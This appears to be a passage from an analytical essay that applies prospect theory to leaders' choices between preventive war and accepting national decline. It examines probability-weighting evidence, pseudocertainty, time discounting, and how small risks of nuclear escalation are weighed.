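| Tversky and Kahneman, gains | 0.61 | 0.88 | 11% |
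| Camerer and Ho, gains | 0.56 | 0.88 (borrowed) | 7.5% |

All of these parameters make war more attractive than expected loss does, and favour war at the 30 per cent chance of success in the worked case. At a 15 per cent chance, some favour war and others favour decline. The exact threshold is therefore unreliable, and four of the five estimates also come from gambles over gains rather than losses.

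Abdellaoui and colleagues raise a further objection to the two estimates from Bernheim and Sprenger. If every gamble in an experiment has only one prize, raising the weight and the value to the same power leaves every choice unchanged, so the data cannot separate the weighting function from the value curve. This does not affect the thresholds of 20 and 25 per cent, but an analyst relying on such data could not draw the worked case's conclusion that weighting, rather than the value curve, accounts for the choice. The 1992 data are better in this respect because they include gambles with two non-zero outcomes.

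Individuals differ too. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole fourfold pattern, and the other three tended to gamble even when a loss was unlikely. When the students valued the same gambles in different sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55. How a student treated likely losses was almost uncorrelated with how the same student treated unlikely ones. A prime minister's record of gambling to avoid probable defeats is therefore poor evidence of how he will treat a small chance of disaster. Harrison and Ross (2017) argue in *The empirical adequacy of cumulative prospect theory* that people differ even in which theory describes them.

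People still seem to overweight small chances when the stakes are high. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in a session. The students valued a 5 per cent chance of a prize at about three times its average payoff. The gambles involved gains, and the students showed little of the usual caution when the chance of winning was moderate or high.

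A harder problem is that leaders don't know the odds. People's willingness to bet depends partly on the source of the uncertainty. They often prefer betting on events in a field they know well to betting on a chance device with the same odds. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that different kinds of event may need different weighting functions. Generals who trust their own judgement of a campaign may give victory more weight than the value in the table, but no published estimate covers that case.

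The parameters can vary so much that an analyst who chooses them after the event can explain almost any decision. In *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making*, Vieider and Vis (2019) warn about this kind of fitting in political science. It is safer to write down the outcomes, probabilities and parameters before looking at what the leaders chose, and to report the result for more than one row of the table.

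### Whether an outcome's rank affects its weight

The cumulative method assumes that a loss gets a different weight when it is the worst possible outcome than when it is the middle one. Bernheim and Sprenger tested the same assumption for gains. Their gambles had three possible prizes, two of which were $24 and $18. They asked how much people would give up from the $18 prize to add $5 to the $24 prize, which had a 30 per cent chance. Then they moved the third prize from above $24 to below it, which made the $24 prize the best outcome instead of the middle one without changing its probability.

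If rank matters, the weight of the $24 prize should jump. Under the 1992 parameters for gains, it should nearly double when the third prize has a 40 per cent chance. *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Bernheim and Sprenger, 2019), a preliminary version of the paper, reports estimated changes of between −3 and +3 per cent.

Bernheim and Sprenger measured how the weights responded to changes in probability and ruled out the possibility that people weight probabilities almost exactly as stated. If people did, rank would make no difference and the theory could still hold. Going back to separate weights doesn't work either, because they predict violations of dominance that people did not show. Bernheim and Sprenger proposed instead that people dislike options with many outcomes, and that the certainty effect is a special case of this dislike.

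Abdellaoui and colleagues reply that the participants took a shortcut. In the main experiment, each person answered 980 questions about nearly identical gambles, for a 30 per cent chance of a few extra dollars. The third prize was the same in both options and always appeared in the same column, so the easiest way to answer was to ignore it. Anyone who ignores it will show no effect of rank, whatever their preferences. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite an older experiment by Elke Weber and Britt Kirsner that made the shortcut harder to use by asking people to price the gambles. That experiment found that rank did matter.

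A second experiment by Bernheim and Sprenger had no common prize to ignore, and it also showed no effect of rank. Abdellaoui and colleagues think its gambles were still too complicated for the money at stake. Their shortcut argument is persuasive for the first experiment but more speculative for the second. They also argue for keeping cumulative weights by constructing a gamble that separate weights value at 6.90, even though its best prize is barely above 1.

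The dispute matters for a state's choice when the war has more than one bad ending. In the three-outcome example, cumulative weights gave war a felt loss of 55.0 and made it the better choice. Separate weights leave the weight on crushing defeat at 0.170 but raise the weight on limited defeat from 0.418 to 0.518. War's felt loss rises to 62.0, so the state accepts decline. A dislike of options with many outcomes would also count against war, since decline has only one outcome. But Abdellaoui and colleagues report that most studies of gains find a preference for more outcomes, and little of the dispute has concerned losses.

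Both methods give the same answer in the two-outcome case. When more than two outcomes are necessary, the analyst should use both methods and make no firm prediction if their answers conflict.

### Whether the weights reflect a taste or a mistake

The formula describes how people choose, but researchers disagree about why. The reason affects whether good advice could change a leader's mind.

One possible explanation is that people are unsure how to value a gamble, so they cautiously treat its probability as closer to one half than it is. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber call a person's doubt about which decision is best for them cognitive uncertainty. *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”* (Enke and Graeber, 2026) says the central finding of this research is that people who report more cognitive uncertainty respond less to the facts of a problem. Suppose doubt moves a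 leader's weight for any uncertain outcome a third of the way towards one half. A 70 per cent chance of defeat then counts as 63 per cent, and the figure for war in the worked case falls to 52.1, below the 57.5 for decline. Decline keeps its full weight because the leader regards it as certain. If this explanation is right, the bias should be largest when leaders find the choice hardest to think through, and better staff work should reduce it.

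*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against this account. The common-ratio effect was weaker among less confident choices, whereas the account suggests it should be stronger. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues also asked people why they were unsure. The most common reason was that they couldn't know what they would receive, which suggests that many people were reporting the risk in the gamble rather than doubt about their decision. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74 per cent of the answers that put this reason first, people said the risk made it hard to know which choice was best. This supports Enke and Graeber's view that the confidence question measures doubt about the decision, but it doesn't explain why the common-ratio effect was stronger among more confident choices.

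In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea removed the risk and found that the fourfold pattern remained. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes containing money. In the ordinary version, the computer opened one box at random, so if 90 boxes held a loss of $25 and the rest held nothing, participants had a 90 per cent chance of losing $25. In the "mirror" version, the computer opened every box and the outcome was their average. The same boxes then gave a certain loss of $22.50, so valuing them at any other amount was a mistake.

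People made that mistake in the same directions as with real gambles. Averaged across the problems, the fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors, and people who showed it strongly in one version tended to show it strongly in the other. Only 14 per cent showed it with gambles and not with mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of what researchers call probability weighting comes from the difficulty of combining numbers and is weak evidence about people's taste for risk.

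Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed Ryan Oprea's data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025) and attributed his results to participants' confusion. Three-quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors correctly and gambles as prospect theory predicts. On the research blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn added that 21 per cent of participants, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance. He also noted that careless answers can look like probability weighting, because a person who picks a sure amount at random will usually value a 10 per cent chance too highly and a 90 per cent chance too little.

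That last point also applies to the 1992 experiment, because its students chose from lists of sure amounts too. If carelessness affected their answers, the 0.69 estimate overstates the distortion, and the true threshold in the worked case is closer to 30 per cent than to 17. But Simonsohn doubts that error was a large part of earlier results, and the students had individual, carefully run sessions. The 1979 problems were simple choices between two options, where random answers would push the result towards an even split.

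In his *Initial Reply* (2025), Oprea showed that the disagreement depends heavily on which average one uses. Among people with no comprehension errors, the mean valuation of mirrors still departed from the correct amount in the direction of prospect theory, as did about three-quarters of their valuation errors. He added that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that error rates fell sharply as people worked through them. Follow-up experiments with simple two-option choices have given conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated mirrors and gambles almost alike, while Data Colada reports one by George Wu in which they treated them very differently.

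The largest test so far supports the critics. Bernheim and colleagues ran experiments with over 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, and in some versions stressed that the riskless tasks contained no risk. Among people who understood this, the common-ratio effect remained strong for gambles but was much weaker in the riskless tasks. Bernheim and colleagues did not set out to test the fourfold pattern for losses, which matters most for a declining state.

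Peter Wakker, a leading theorist of prospect theory, thinks the argument wrongly treats complexity and prospect theory as competing explanations. In Wakker (2025), *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, he points out that Kahneman and Tversky never presented probability weighting as rational and from the start traced it to general habits of perception. Finding the same pattern without risk therefore supports their theory, and complexity helps to explain the pattern. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, also denies that he wants complexity to replace prospect theory.

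An analyst predicting what an unadvised leader will do can use the same formula under any of these explanations. The explanations differ on how the leader will respond when an adviser shows him that war has an expected loss of 105 and decline a loss of 100. If the weighting comes from difficulty with the numbers, the comparison should make war less attractive. If it reflects how much he wants a 30 per cent chance of losing nothing, he may understand the arithmetic and still choose war.

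If Oprea's explanation is right, the way decline is described would also matter. People in his experiment misjudged a certain loss when it was split into pieces, and they treated one spread over 90 of 100 boxes as smaller than it was. By the same reasoning, a cabinet given a long list of lost markets, allies and bases might find decline more bearable than a cabinet given a single figure. This is an inference from losses of a few dollars, and no experiment has tested it with national decline.

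## How to check whether the decline is really certain

The leaders in the worked case believed that they were certain to lose 100 points if they chose peace. Forecasts of national decline rarely justify that much confidence.

### How much doubt is enough

Suppose that only the chance of decline changes in the worked case. War keeps its felt loss of 48.3.

| Chance of decline | Expected loss from peace | Decision weight | Felt loss from peace | Choice |
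|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1 | 57.5 | War |
| 95% | 95 | 0.850 | 48.9 | War, narrowly |
| 90% | 90 | 0.775 | 44.6 | Peace |
| 80% | 80 | 0.669 | 38.5 | Peace |

The choice between war and decline switches when the probability of decline is about 94 per cent. Lowering that probability from 100 to 95 per cent reduces the weight of the loss by 0.15, and lowering it from 95 to 90 per cent reduces the weight by half as much.

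The other four sets of parameters used earlier also favour peace at 90 per cent. At 95 per cent, two favour war and two favour peace. The formula is least reliable this close to certainty, and some leaders probably treat a 95 per cent chance as a sure thing, so the exact figure of 94 doesn't mean much.

An analyst predicting what leaders will do needs the probability that the leaders believe, however unreasonable it is, but one advising them needs the best available estimate, which may be very different.

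### Four questions about the decline

A forecast that a state will suffer from its rival's rise usually combines several forecasts. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each is conditional on the answers to the earlier questions being bad for the state.

| Question | Evidence to look for | Chance that it goes against the state |
|---|---|---|
| Will the rival's lead materialise? | A named capability, a date, and whether the programme is on schedule | 90% |
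| Will the lead last? | How quickly others could copy it, and whether it rests on a temporary advantage | 80% |
| Will the rival exploit it? | Territorial disputes, past demands, and what the rival could gain | 70% |
| Will the state fail to adapt or find allies? | Arms it could buy or build, possible allies, and room for economic reform | 80% |

Multiplying the four probabilities, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, gives about 40 per cent. A 40 per cent chance of losing 100 has a felt loss of about 22.7, less than half that of war. Even if a minister puts 98 per cent on each answer, the overall chance is 92 per cent, which is low enough that peace has the smaller felt loss under these parameters.

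The questions follow Levy's conditions for preventive war, and some of his cases show what the evidence might look like. Before attacking Russia in 1904, Japan feared the completion of the trans-Siberian railway, the growth of Russia's Far Eastern fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur. A staff officer could have tracked all three, which is much harder to do with a general sense that Russia is rising. After Czechoslovakia sold arms to Egypt in 1955, Israeli leaders had specific reasons to be pessimistic about the last two questions, because they thought another war was inevitable and had failed to get arms from France or the United States. Levy adds that a declining state is more likely to find allies when there are several great powers than when there are two.

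The checks can also lead an analyst to underestimate the risk of decline. British leaders in the mid-1930s asked whether Germany's gains would last, and got the answer wrong. An analyst can also make almost any forecast look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Ten steps at 90 per cent each leave only a 35 per cent chance of decline. Each probability also has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A rival that has built a lead is probably strong enough to keep it for a while, so the probability that the lead lasts should be higher than it would be without that assumption. It helps to estimate the overall chance of decline directly before splitting it into steps, and to explain any large difference between the two results.

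A good answer late in the table still leaves some loss. A state whose rival holds a lasting lead but doesn't press it has less bargaining power than before. Suppose the state loses 30 points in such cases. Peace then has a 40 per cent chance of losing 100, a 32 per cent chance of losing 30 and a 28 per cent chance of losing nothing. Under the cumulative method, the felt loss from peace is 26.8, still well below war's.

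War needs the same scrutiny. Levy points out that a preventive strike may not be worth the risk if the adversary can rebuild within a few years. In the worked case, victory permanently prevented the loss. If a beaten rival had a one-in-three chance of recovering and imposing the loss of 100, the chance of losing nothing would fall from 30 to 20 per cent, and war's felt loss would rise from 48.3 to 53.0.

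### Treating a conditional loss as certain

Leaders may know about these doubts and still leave them out of the decision. One reason is the pseudo-certainty effect, in which people treat an outcome as certain when it is certain only if an earlier, uncertain event happens.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, demonstrated the pseudocertainty effect with a two-stage game. Players have a 75 per cent chance of being eliminated in the first stage and winning nothing. Before the game starts, they choose whether reaching the second stage will give them $30 for sure or an 80 per cent chance of $45. Tversky and Kahneman gave this problem and two simpler ones to separate groups of 77 to 85 students, and told them that one participant in ten would play for real money.

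| Problem | Smaller prize | Chose it | Larger prize | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, with a sure prize | $30 for sure | 78% | 80% chance of $45 | 22% |
| Two stages | $30 for sure in the second stage | 74% | 80% chance of $45 in the second stage | 26% |
| One stage, with the odds of the two-stage game | 25% chance of $30 | 42% | 20% chance of $45 | 58% |

The last two problems offer the same prizes at the same overall odds. In the two-stage game, a player has a 25 per cent chance of reaching the second stage, so the overall chance of winning is 25 per cent for the $30 and a quarter of 80 per cent, or 20 per cent, for the other option. Yet the students answered the two-stage game almost as if the first stage did not exist.

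The effect also appeared with losses, which are closer to the problem of decline. In a question about an epidemic, most people preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75. When the choice was between a 10 per cent chance of losing 75 lives and an 8 per cent chance of losing 100, most preferred the 10 per cent chance of losing 75. Tversky and Kahneman then reworded the second choice to say that there was a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous virus was responsible, and that if it was, one programme would lose 75 lives for sure and the other would have an 80 per cent chance of losing 100. People went back to avoiding the "sure" loss, although there was a 90 per cent chance that nobody would die under either programme.

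A cabinet could make the same mistake by asking only what will happen once the rival is ahead. It would then choose war even if it estimated the overall chance of decline at 40 per cent, which is low enough to favour peace.

Preventive war doesn't fit the experiments perfectly, though. Tversky and Kahneman expect people to ignore an early stage when it can end all the options the same way, such as by eliminating the player from the game. In preventive war, the options end differently even if the rival's programme fails, because a state that attacked has already fought a war while a state that stayed at peace has lost nothing. Leaders who ignore the first stage would therefore be ignoring the main argument for peace, and the experiments did not test whether people overlook a stage that matters this much.

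### Israel and the Sinai

Kahneman and Renshon applied the idea to Israel's negotiations with Egypt in the 1970s. Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula in 1967, and holding it kept Arab armies away from Israel's borders. Israeli hawks strongly opposed giving it back, and Kahneman and Renshon think the hawks nearly won the argument.

Their explanation is that the hawks concentrated on the second stage of a two-stage problem. The Sinai would certainly help if another war came, but war itself was uncertain, and giving up the Sinai might make it less likely. The chance of losing a war is the chance that war breaks out multiplied by the chance of defeat if it does.

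Suppose keeping the Sinai left a 50 per cent chance of war and a 10 per cent chance of defeat in that war. Suppose returning it cut the chance of war to 10 per cent but raised the chance of defeat to 30 per cent. Someone who thinks only about the war would keep the territory. Overall, though, the chance of losing a war is 5 per cent with the Sinai and 3 per cent without it. (These numbers are made up to show the logic.)

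Israel agreed to return the Sinai in the 1978 Camp David Accords. Kahneman and Renshon take the decades of peace that followed as a strong sign that the hawks were wrong.

This is an interpretation rather than a test. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision. They cite no evidence that the hawks failed to consider the chance of war, and someone who thought another war very likely whatever Israel did could have opposed the withdrawal without any bias. Egypt had attacked only four years before the talks began. The later peace doesn't show that the hawks were biased, because a sensible estimate can turn out wrong.

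Leaders who ignore the chance of war also ignore their own influence on it. How the declining state treats a rival may affect whether the rival later exploits its lead, so an analyst should estimate the probability of that separately for each policy the state could follow. Such estimates may be unpersuasive in a debate because, as Kahneman and Renshon note, "we should not assume that war will surely occur" sounds feeble.

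### When the loss lies years ahead

Decline usually takes years, while the costs of war begin at once. Delay seems to weaken the certainty effect. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma (1995) offered people 100 guilders immediately or 110 guilders in four weeks, and 82 per cent took the 100. When both payments were delayed by another 26 weeks, only 37 per cent chose the earlier one. Making the payments uncertain had a similar effect. When each had a 50 per cent chance of being paid, 39 per cent chose the immediate 100, and adding the 26-week delay reduced that only to 33 per cent.

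One explanation is that people never regard a future payment as completely certain. In *Risk in Time*, Epper and Fehr-Duda develop this idea from work by the economist Yoram Halevy. They assume that something could always go wrong before a promised outcome arrives, so only immediate outcomes get the full weight of certainty.

The same assumption can change the result of the worked case. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that something unforeseen prevents the decline, a decline ten years away is about 90 per cent likely, and the parameters give peace a higher value than war. A decline five years away is about 95 per cent likely, and the parameters still give war a slightly higher value.

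The effect of delay depends on whether the war is delayed too. If decline and war were both distant enough to have a one-in-ten chance of never happening, decline would have a felt loss of 44.6 and war 44.2. War's advantage would shrink from nine points in the original case to 0.4. A distant decline favours peace more clearly when the alternative is a war that starts now.

Researchers are less sure of the link between delay and certainty than this arithmetic implies. Halevy originally argued that people who become more patient about distant payments must also show the certainty effect. A later correction, *Strotz meets Allais*, limits that claim to cases where patience meets an extra condition about how people measure time. *Now for sure or later with a risk?* (Konstantinidis, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies that treat delay as a form of uncertainty, but also quotes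 a warning that their interaction is "complex and not easily understood". Keren and Roelofsma's experiment also involved small gains rather than losses.

Leaders may discount a loss because it is in the future, even if they are certain it will happen. At 3 per cent a year, a felt loss of 57.5 in ten years counts as 42.8 today, which is less than the felt loss from war. Any rate above about 1.8 per cent favours peace. These figures are for a decline that arrives as a single loss in year ten. If the losses begin sooner, discounting does less to favour peace.

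According to *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice* (Streich and Levy, 2007), people discount losses less than gains and large amounts less than small ones, and their discount rates fall as the delay grows. Levy infers that the slower discounting of losses strengthens the motive for preventive war, because future decline matters more to leaders. That is right, but a loss that people discount slowly still counts for less than an immediate one. Slower discounting makes waiting less attractive without giving leaders a positive reason to fight early.

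War's immediate and certain losses may matter more. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tedious tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made just before the work began. Workers were far more biased towards the present when the consequence was certain. The losses from mobilisation and the first casualties are immediate and almost certain. The worked case left them out by assuming that victory could involve no loss. Adding a sure loss of 20 points to both victory and defeat raises war's felt loss from 48.3 to 59.7, and leaders then prefer decline even when it is certain.

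Politicians also have their own reasons to wait. Levy notes that leaders suffer the political consequences of a war themselves but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors, and that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after a defeat. Dvir (2021), in a dissertation on international conflict, cautions that scholars often explain decisions by time horizons without making clear how those horizons rule out some policies.

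### When the window is closing

Waiting is attractive partly because leaders can change their minds later. They lose that advantage if their chance of winning a war is about to collapse.

Suppose a state that goes to war now has a 50 per cent chance of winning and losing nothing, and a 50 per cent chance of being defeated and losing 150. Its expected loss is 75. If it stays at peace, there is an 80 per cent chance that it will decline and lose 100, an expected loss of 80, so a government that goes by expected loss would fight. But suppose it will know within a year whether the decline is real, and its chance of winning will still be 45 per cent by then. It can wait, and fight only if the decline is real. The later war would have an expected loss of 82.5, but there is only an 80 per cent chance that the state would have to fight it, so waiting has an expected loss of 66, which is lower than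 that of fighting now.

If the chance of winning will drop to 20 per cent, a war next year has an expected loss of 120, which is worse than accepting the decline. Waiting then has an expected loss of 80, so the government should attack now. In this example, waiting is the better policy if next year's chance of winning is above 37.5 per cent.

That calculation involves no bias, but a closing window probably also strengthens the psychological pull of war. A threat due in months leaves less time for the forecast to prove wrong, and leaders have less reason to discount it. They may also see losing the military option as a separate sure loss, suffered as soon as they decide to wait. Kahneman and Renshon write that the only thing worse than a sure loss is one "that is both sure and immediate". No experiment cited here has tested this with a closing opportunity for war.

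A minister who argues that the state must fight now or never is forecasting both that the decline will happen and that the state will not be able to fight effectively later. The second forecast needs its own evidence. The most useful questions for the military are what the chance of victory would be in a year and what information the government could gather before then.

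## How a small chance of nuclear escalation is weighed

The calculations so far have assumed that war ends in victory or ordinary defeat. When the rival or one of its allies has nuclear weapons, leaders also face an escalation risk, the chance that a limited attack or a conventional war becomes nuclear. Even if they put that chance at only 1 per cent, they have to decide how much weight to give it.

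A small chance of nuclear escalation could restrain a declining state if its leaders overweight that chance, but not if they ignore it. People usually avoid a gamble that carries a small chance of a large loss, but Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that people may ignore the smallest probabilities instead of overweighting them. Prospect theory has no rule for predicting which will happen.

### A nuclear outcome in the worked case

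In the worked case, decline means a certain loss of 100 points, and war has a 70 per cent chance of a 150-point loss. Suppose war now has a 1 per cent chance of becoming nuclear, with a loss of 2,000 points. That leaves a 69 per cent chance of ordinary defeat and a 30 per cent chance of losing nothing. War's expected loss rises from 105 to 123.5 points, so decline is better on expected loss by a wider margin than before.

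A loss of 2,000 has a felt loss of about 803. Under the cumulative method, nuclear war and ordinary defeat share the weight of 0.588 that defeat had before. The result depends on how leaders treat the 1 per cent:

| Treatment of the 1% chance | Weight of nuclear war | Weight of ordinary defeat | War's felt loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overweight it, as the formula predicts | 0.040 | 0.548 | 76.9 | Decline |
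| Give it its true weight | 0.010 | 0.578 | 55.5 | War |
| Ignore it | 0 | 0.588 | 48.3 | War |

Decline has a felt loss of 57.5, so only overweighting prevents the war.

In the middle row, leaders give the nuclear risk its true weight but still choose war, the option with the larger expected loss, because they underweight the likely defeat. If they gave both probabilities their true weights, war would have a felt loss of 64.8 and they would accept decline. Overweighting the nuclear risk offsets the underweighting of defeat. An adviser who talks leaders out of an exaggerated fear of nuclear war without also correcting their hopes of escaping defeat could therefore make a bad war more likely.

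An escalation risk of about 0.2 per cent is enough to make decline the better choice if leaders overweight that risk as the formula predicts, compared with about 1.3 per cent if they give it its true weight.

The figure of 0.2 per cent is unreliable because it is far below the range in which Tversky and Kahneman trusted their formula. The pattern in the table is more robust. Under all five sets of parameters used earlier, leaders accept decline if they overweight the 1 per cent chance and go to war if they ignore it. If they give it its true weight, they choose war under three sets and decline under two. Weighting each outcome separately, instead of cumulatively, produces the same three choices as the table.

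### Why leaders might overweight the risk

Most theories of choice assume that people combine outcomes and probabilities in something like a calculation. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) proposed that emotions play a larger part than those theories allow. Fear depends on how vivid and immediate an outcome seems, and may hardly respond to the odds. In one older experiment, people waiting for an electric shock had much the same heart rate whether its probability was 50 or 100 per cent. A cabinet that has just seen photographs of a burned city may feel about as much dread at a 1 per cent chance of nuclear escalation as at a 10 per cent chance.

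In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) applied this idea to decision weights. They predicted that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people react sharply to a change from impossible to possible or from possible to certain, but less to changes in between. In their best-known experiment, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. The share choosing the kiss was 35 per cent when the chosen prize was certain and 70 per cent when there was only a 1 per cent chance of getting it.

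The kiss experiment's result was not replicated in a much larger test. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, gave 7,218 people the same choice. The kiss was chosen by 51 per cent when it was certain and 47 per cent when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt. The experiment is therefore poor support for any claim about nuclear weapons, including the claim that dread would give a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war even more than the 4 per cent weight in the table. However, the experiment concerned something people want, and dread could still work differently.

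Better evidence on unpleasant outcomes comes from Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*. They asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as memory loss or insomnia. The students then made one set of choices between drugs with different chances of causing side effects, and another between gambles with the same chances of losing money. Each possible loss was the amount that student had said they would pay to avoid the matching side effect.

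Someone who cared only about value and probability would choose the same way in both sets, but the students reversed their choices 46 per cent of the time. They picked the option with the better expected value in 61 per cent of the money problems but only 49 per cent of the drug problems. Many of their drug choices fitted a simple rule of picking the option whose worst outcome was milder, regardless of the probabilities. In a later experiment that tracked which information people looked at, they paid less attention to the probabilities when the outcomes were emotional.

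A leader who used this rule would refuse any war that might become nuclear, whether the chance was 1 per cent or one in a million. From outside, that would look like extreme overweighting. But better intelligence about the odds would not change this leader's decision, whereas a leader who overweights small probabilities would become more willing to fight if the estimate fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

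Comparing worst outcomes does not always favour peace, however. Leaders may believe that a stronger rival could one day attack them with nuclear weapons. The worst outcome of waiting is then also nuclear war, so the comparison gives them no reason to hold back. It also gives them no reason to hold back if nobody has considered nuclear war as a possible outcome.

### How the risk can drop out of the decision

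Kahneman and Tversky (1979) suggested that people simplify a choice before they evaluate it, by rounding probabilities and discarding outcomes that seem extremely unlikely. A government does something similar when its staff prepare options. If a minister asks for the most likely results of a campaign, an officer may sensibly leave out a 1 per cent chance of nuclear escalation. That outcome then has a weight of zero, however terrible the minister would have found it, and the minister may not know that anyone removed it.

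People can also learn to disregard a rare disaster by repeatedly not experiencing it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa the same kinds of gamble in one of two forms. Half read the amounts and probabilities on a screen. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to find out what it produced, before making a single choice for real money.

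In one problem, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64 per cent took the sure loss, as expected if people overweight small chances. Only 28 per cent of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons took it.

Much of the reason is that people stop looking too soon. The students typically pressed each button about seven times, which leaves a nearly even chance of never seeing a loss that occurs one time in ten. Of the 25 students who learned about this problem from the buttons, 12 saw the large loss less often than its true frequency, and all 12 gambled. Of the 13 who saw it at least that often, 6 gambled. Recent draws also matter more than earlier ones. Across all the problems, the later half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of the final choices, against 59 per cent for the earlier half, and a rare event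 is unlikely to be among the most recent draws.

These were small groups playing for cents, but the result has held up. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. On average, the share of choices consistent with underweighting a rare event was 9.7 percentage points higher when people learned from experience than when they read a description. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, and in those choices it was wider for rarer events. A choice between certain decline and a war with a remote chance of disaster involves both a certain option and a rare event.

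In 36 per cent of the trials in which people decided how long to sample, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. That explains most of the gap, but Wulff and colleagues found that some remained even when people's experience closely matched the true odds. People who have seen a rare event as often as its odds predict may still give it less weight than people who have read about it.

Hertwig and colleagues used the experiment to explain why doctors and parents can disagree about a vaccine. A parent reads that 1 child in 14,000 will have a seizure. The doctor knows the same figure but has vaccinated many children and may never have seen a seizure. An analyst who has written "1 per cent" in a briefing and a minister who has been through several crises that all ended quietly could differ in a similar way. If so, the more experienced leader is more likely to neglect the risk. This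 is an inference from an experiment in which people pressed buttons, and a minister isn't in quite the same position. Crises differ from one another, and a narrow escape may frighten a leader even if it ends without disaster.

Leaders can also approve a large risk by taking it in small steps. Suppose a war involves ten decisions, such as striking a base, sinking a ship and crossing a border, and each adds a 0.1 per cent chance of nuclear war, for a total of about 1 per cent. A cabinet that overweights as the formula predicts would refuse the whole plan, because war would have a felt loss of 76.9, compared with 57.5 for decline. But if it considers one step at a time, and compares each with the whole loss from decline, the risk is only 0.1 per cent and the felt loss of war falls to 54.4. The cabinet then approves each step in turn, without ignoring the risk of any of them.

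Overconfidence can have the same practical result for a different reason. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists it among four biases that could make nuclear deterrence fail, along with the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do. The paper also warns that such biases are more dangerous in combination. A better estimate of the odds may help overconfident leaders, but leaders who underweight a risk already have a good estimate and give it too little weight when they decide.

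### How bad a nuclear war feels

The calculation also depends on the felt loss of 803, which does not depend on probability. If leaders feel the disaster less strongly than the value function predicts, even overweighting may not restrain them. In the worked case, leaders who give the 1 per cent chance a weight of 4 per cent still go to war if the felt loss from a nuclear war is no more than about 315. The formula assigns that felt loss to losing about 690 points, rather than 2,000.

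The psychologist Paul Slovic has long studied psychic numbing, the weakening of people's emotional response as the number of victims grows. On a curve like prospect theory's, each additional death matters less than the one before, but Slovic's work suggests that concern sometimes stops growing, or even falls, when the number of victims becomes very large.

Slovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, applied this to the use of nuclear weapons. They surveyed 2,957 American adults, recruited in roughly equal numbers from each sex and each main party. Participants read a mock news article in which Iran attacks the United States in response to sanctions. In every version the Americans will win the ground war, but some participants read that 100 more American soldiers would die, others read figures up to 40,000, and one group read only about political tensions and public opposition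 at home.

The alternative was a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. In nearly all versions it would end the war sooner and prevent any further American deaths. Half of the surveys put the civilian death toll from the strike at 100,000, and the other half put it at 2 million. This is how many people preferred the strike to the ground war:

| Expected American deaths in the ground war | Strike kills 100,000 civilians | Strike kills 2 million civilians |
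|---|---|---|
| No figure given | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |
| All versions together | 31.6% | 27.6% |

Killing twenty times as many civilians reduced overall support by only four percentage points. When 100 American lives were at stake, more than a fifth of participants preferred a nuclear strike.

Participants noticed the difference more when they saw both strikes together. Those who had first considered only the larger strike then chose again, with the smaller one as an added option. The larger strike lost most of its supporters, but support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent. One participant described the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain". A cabinet could respond the same way if its staff present a limited nuclear strike next to an all-out one.

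The survey also tested the value curve. Some participants were told that the strike would reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, and others that it would reduce them from 8,000 to zero. The strike would save 8,000 lives in both cases, but it had more support when it eliminated the deaths entirely.

Participants who endorsed at least five of eight punitive attitudes, on matters such as the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer, were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who endorsed one or none. Because people differ this much, a survey average may poorly predict what a particular president would choose.

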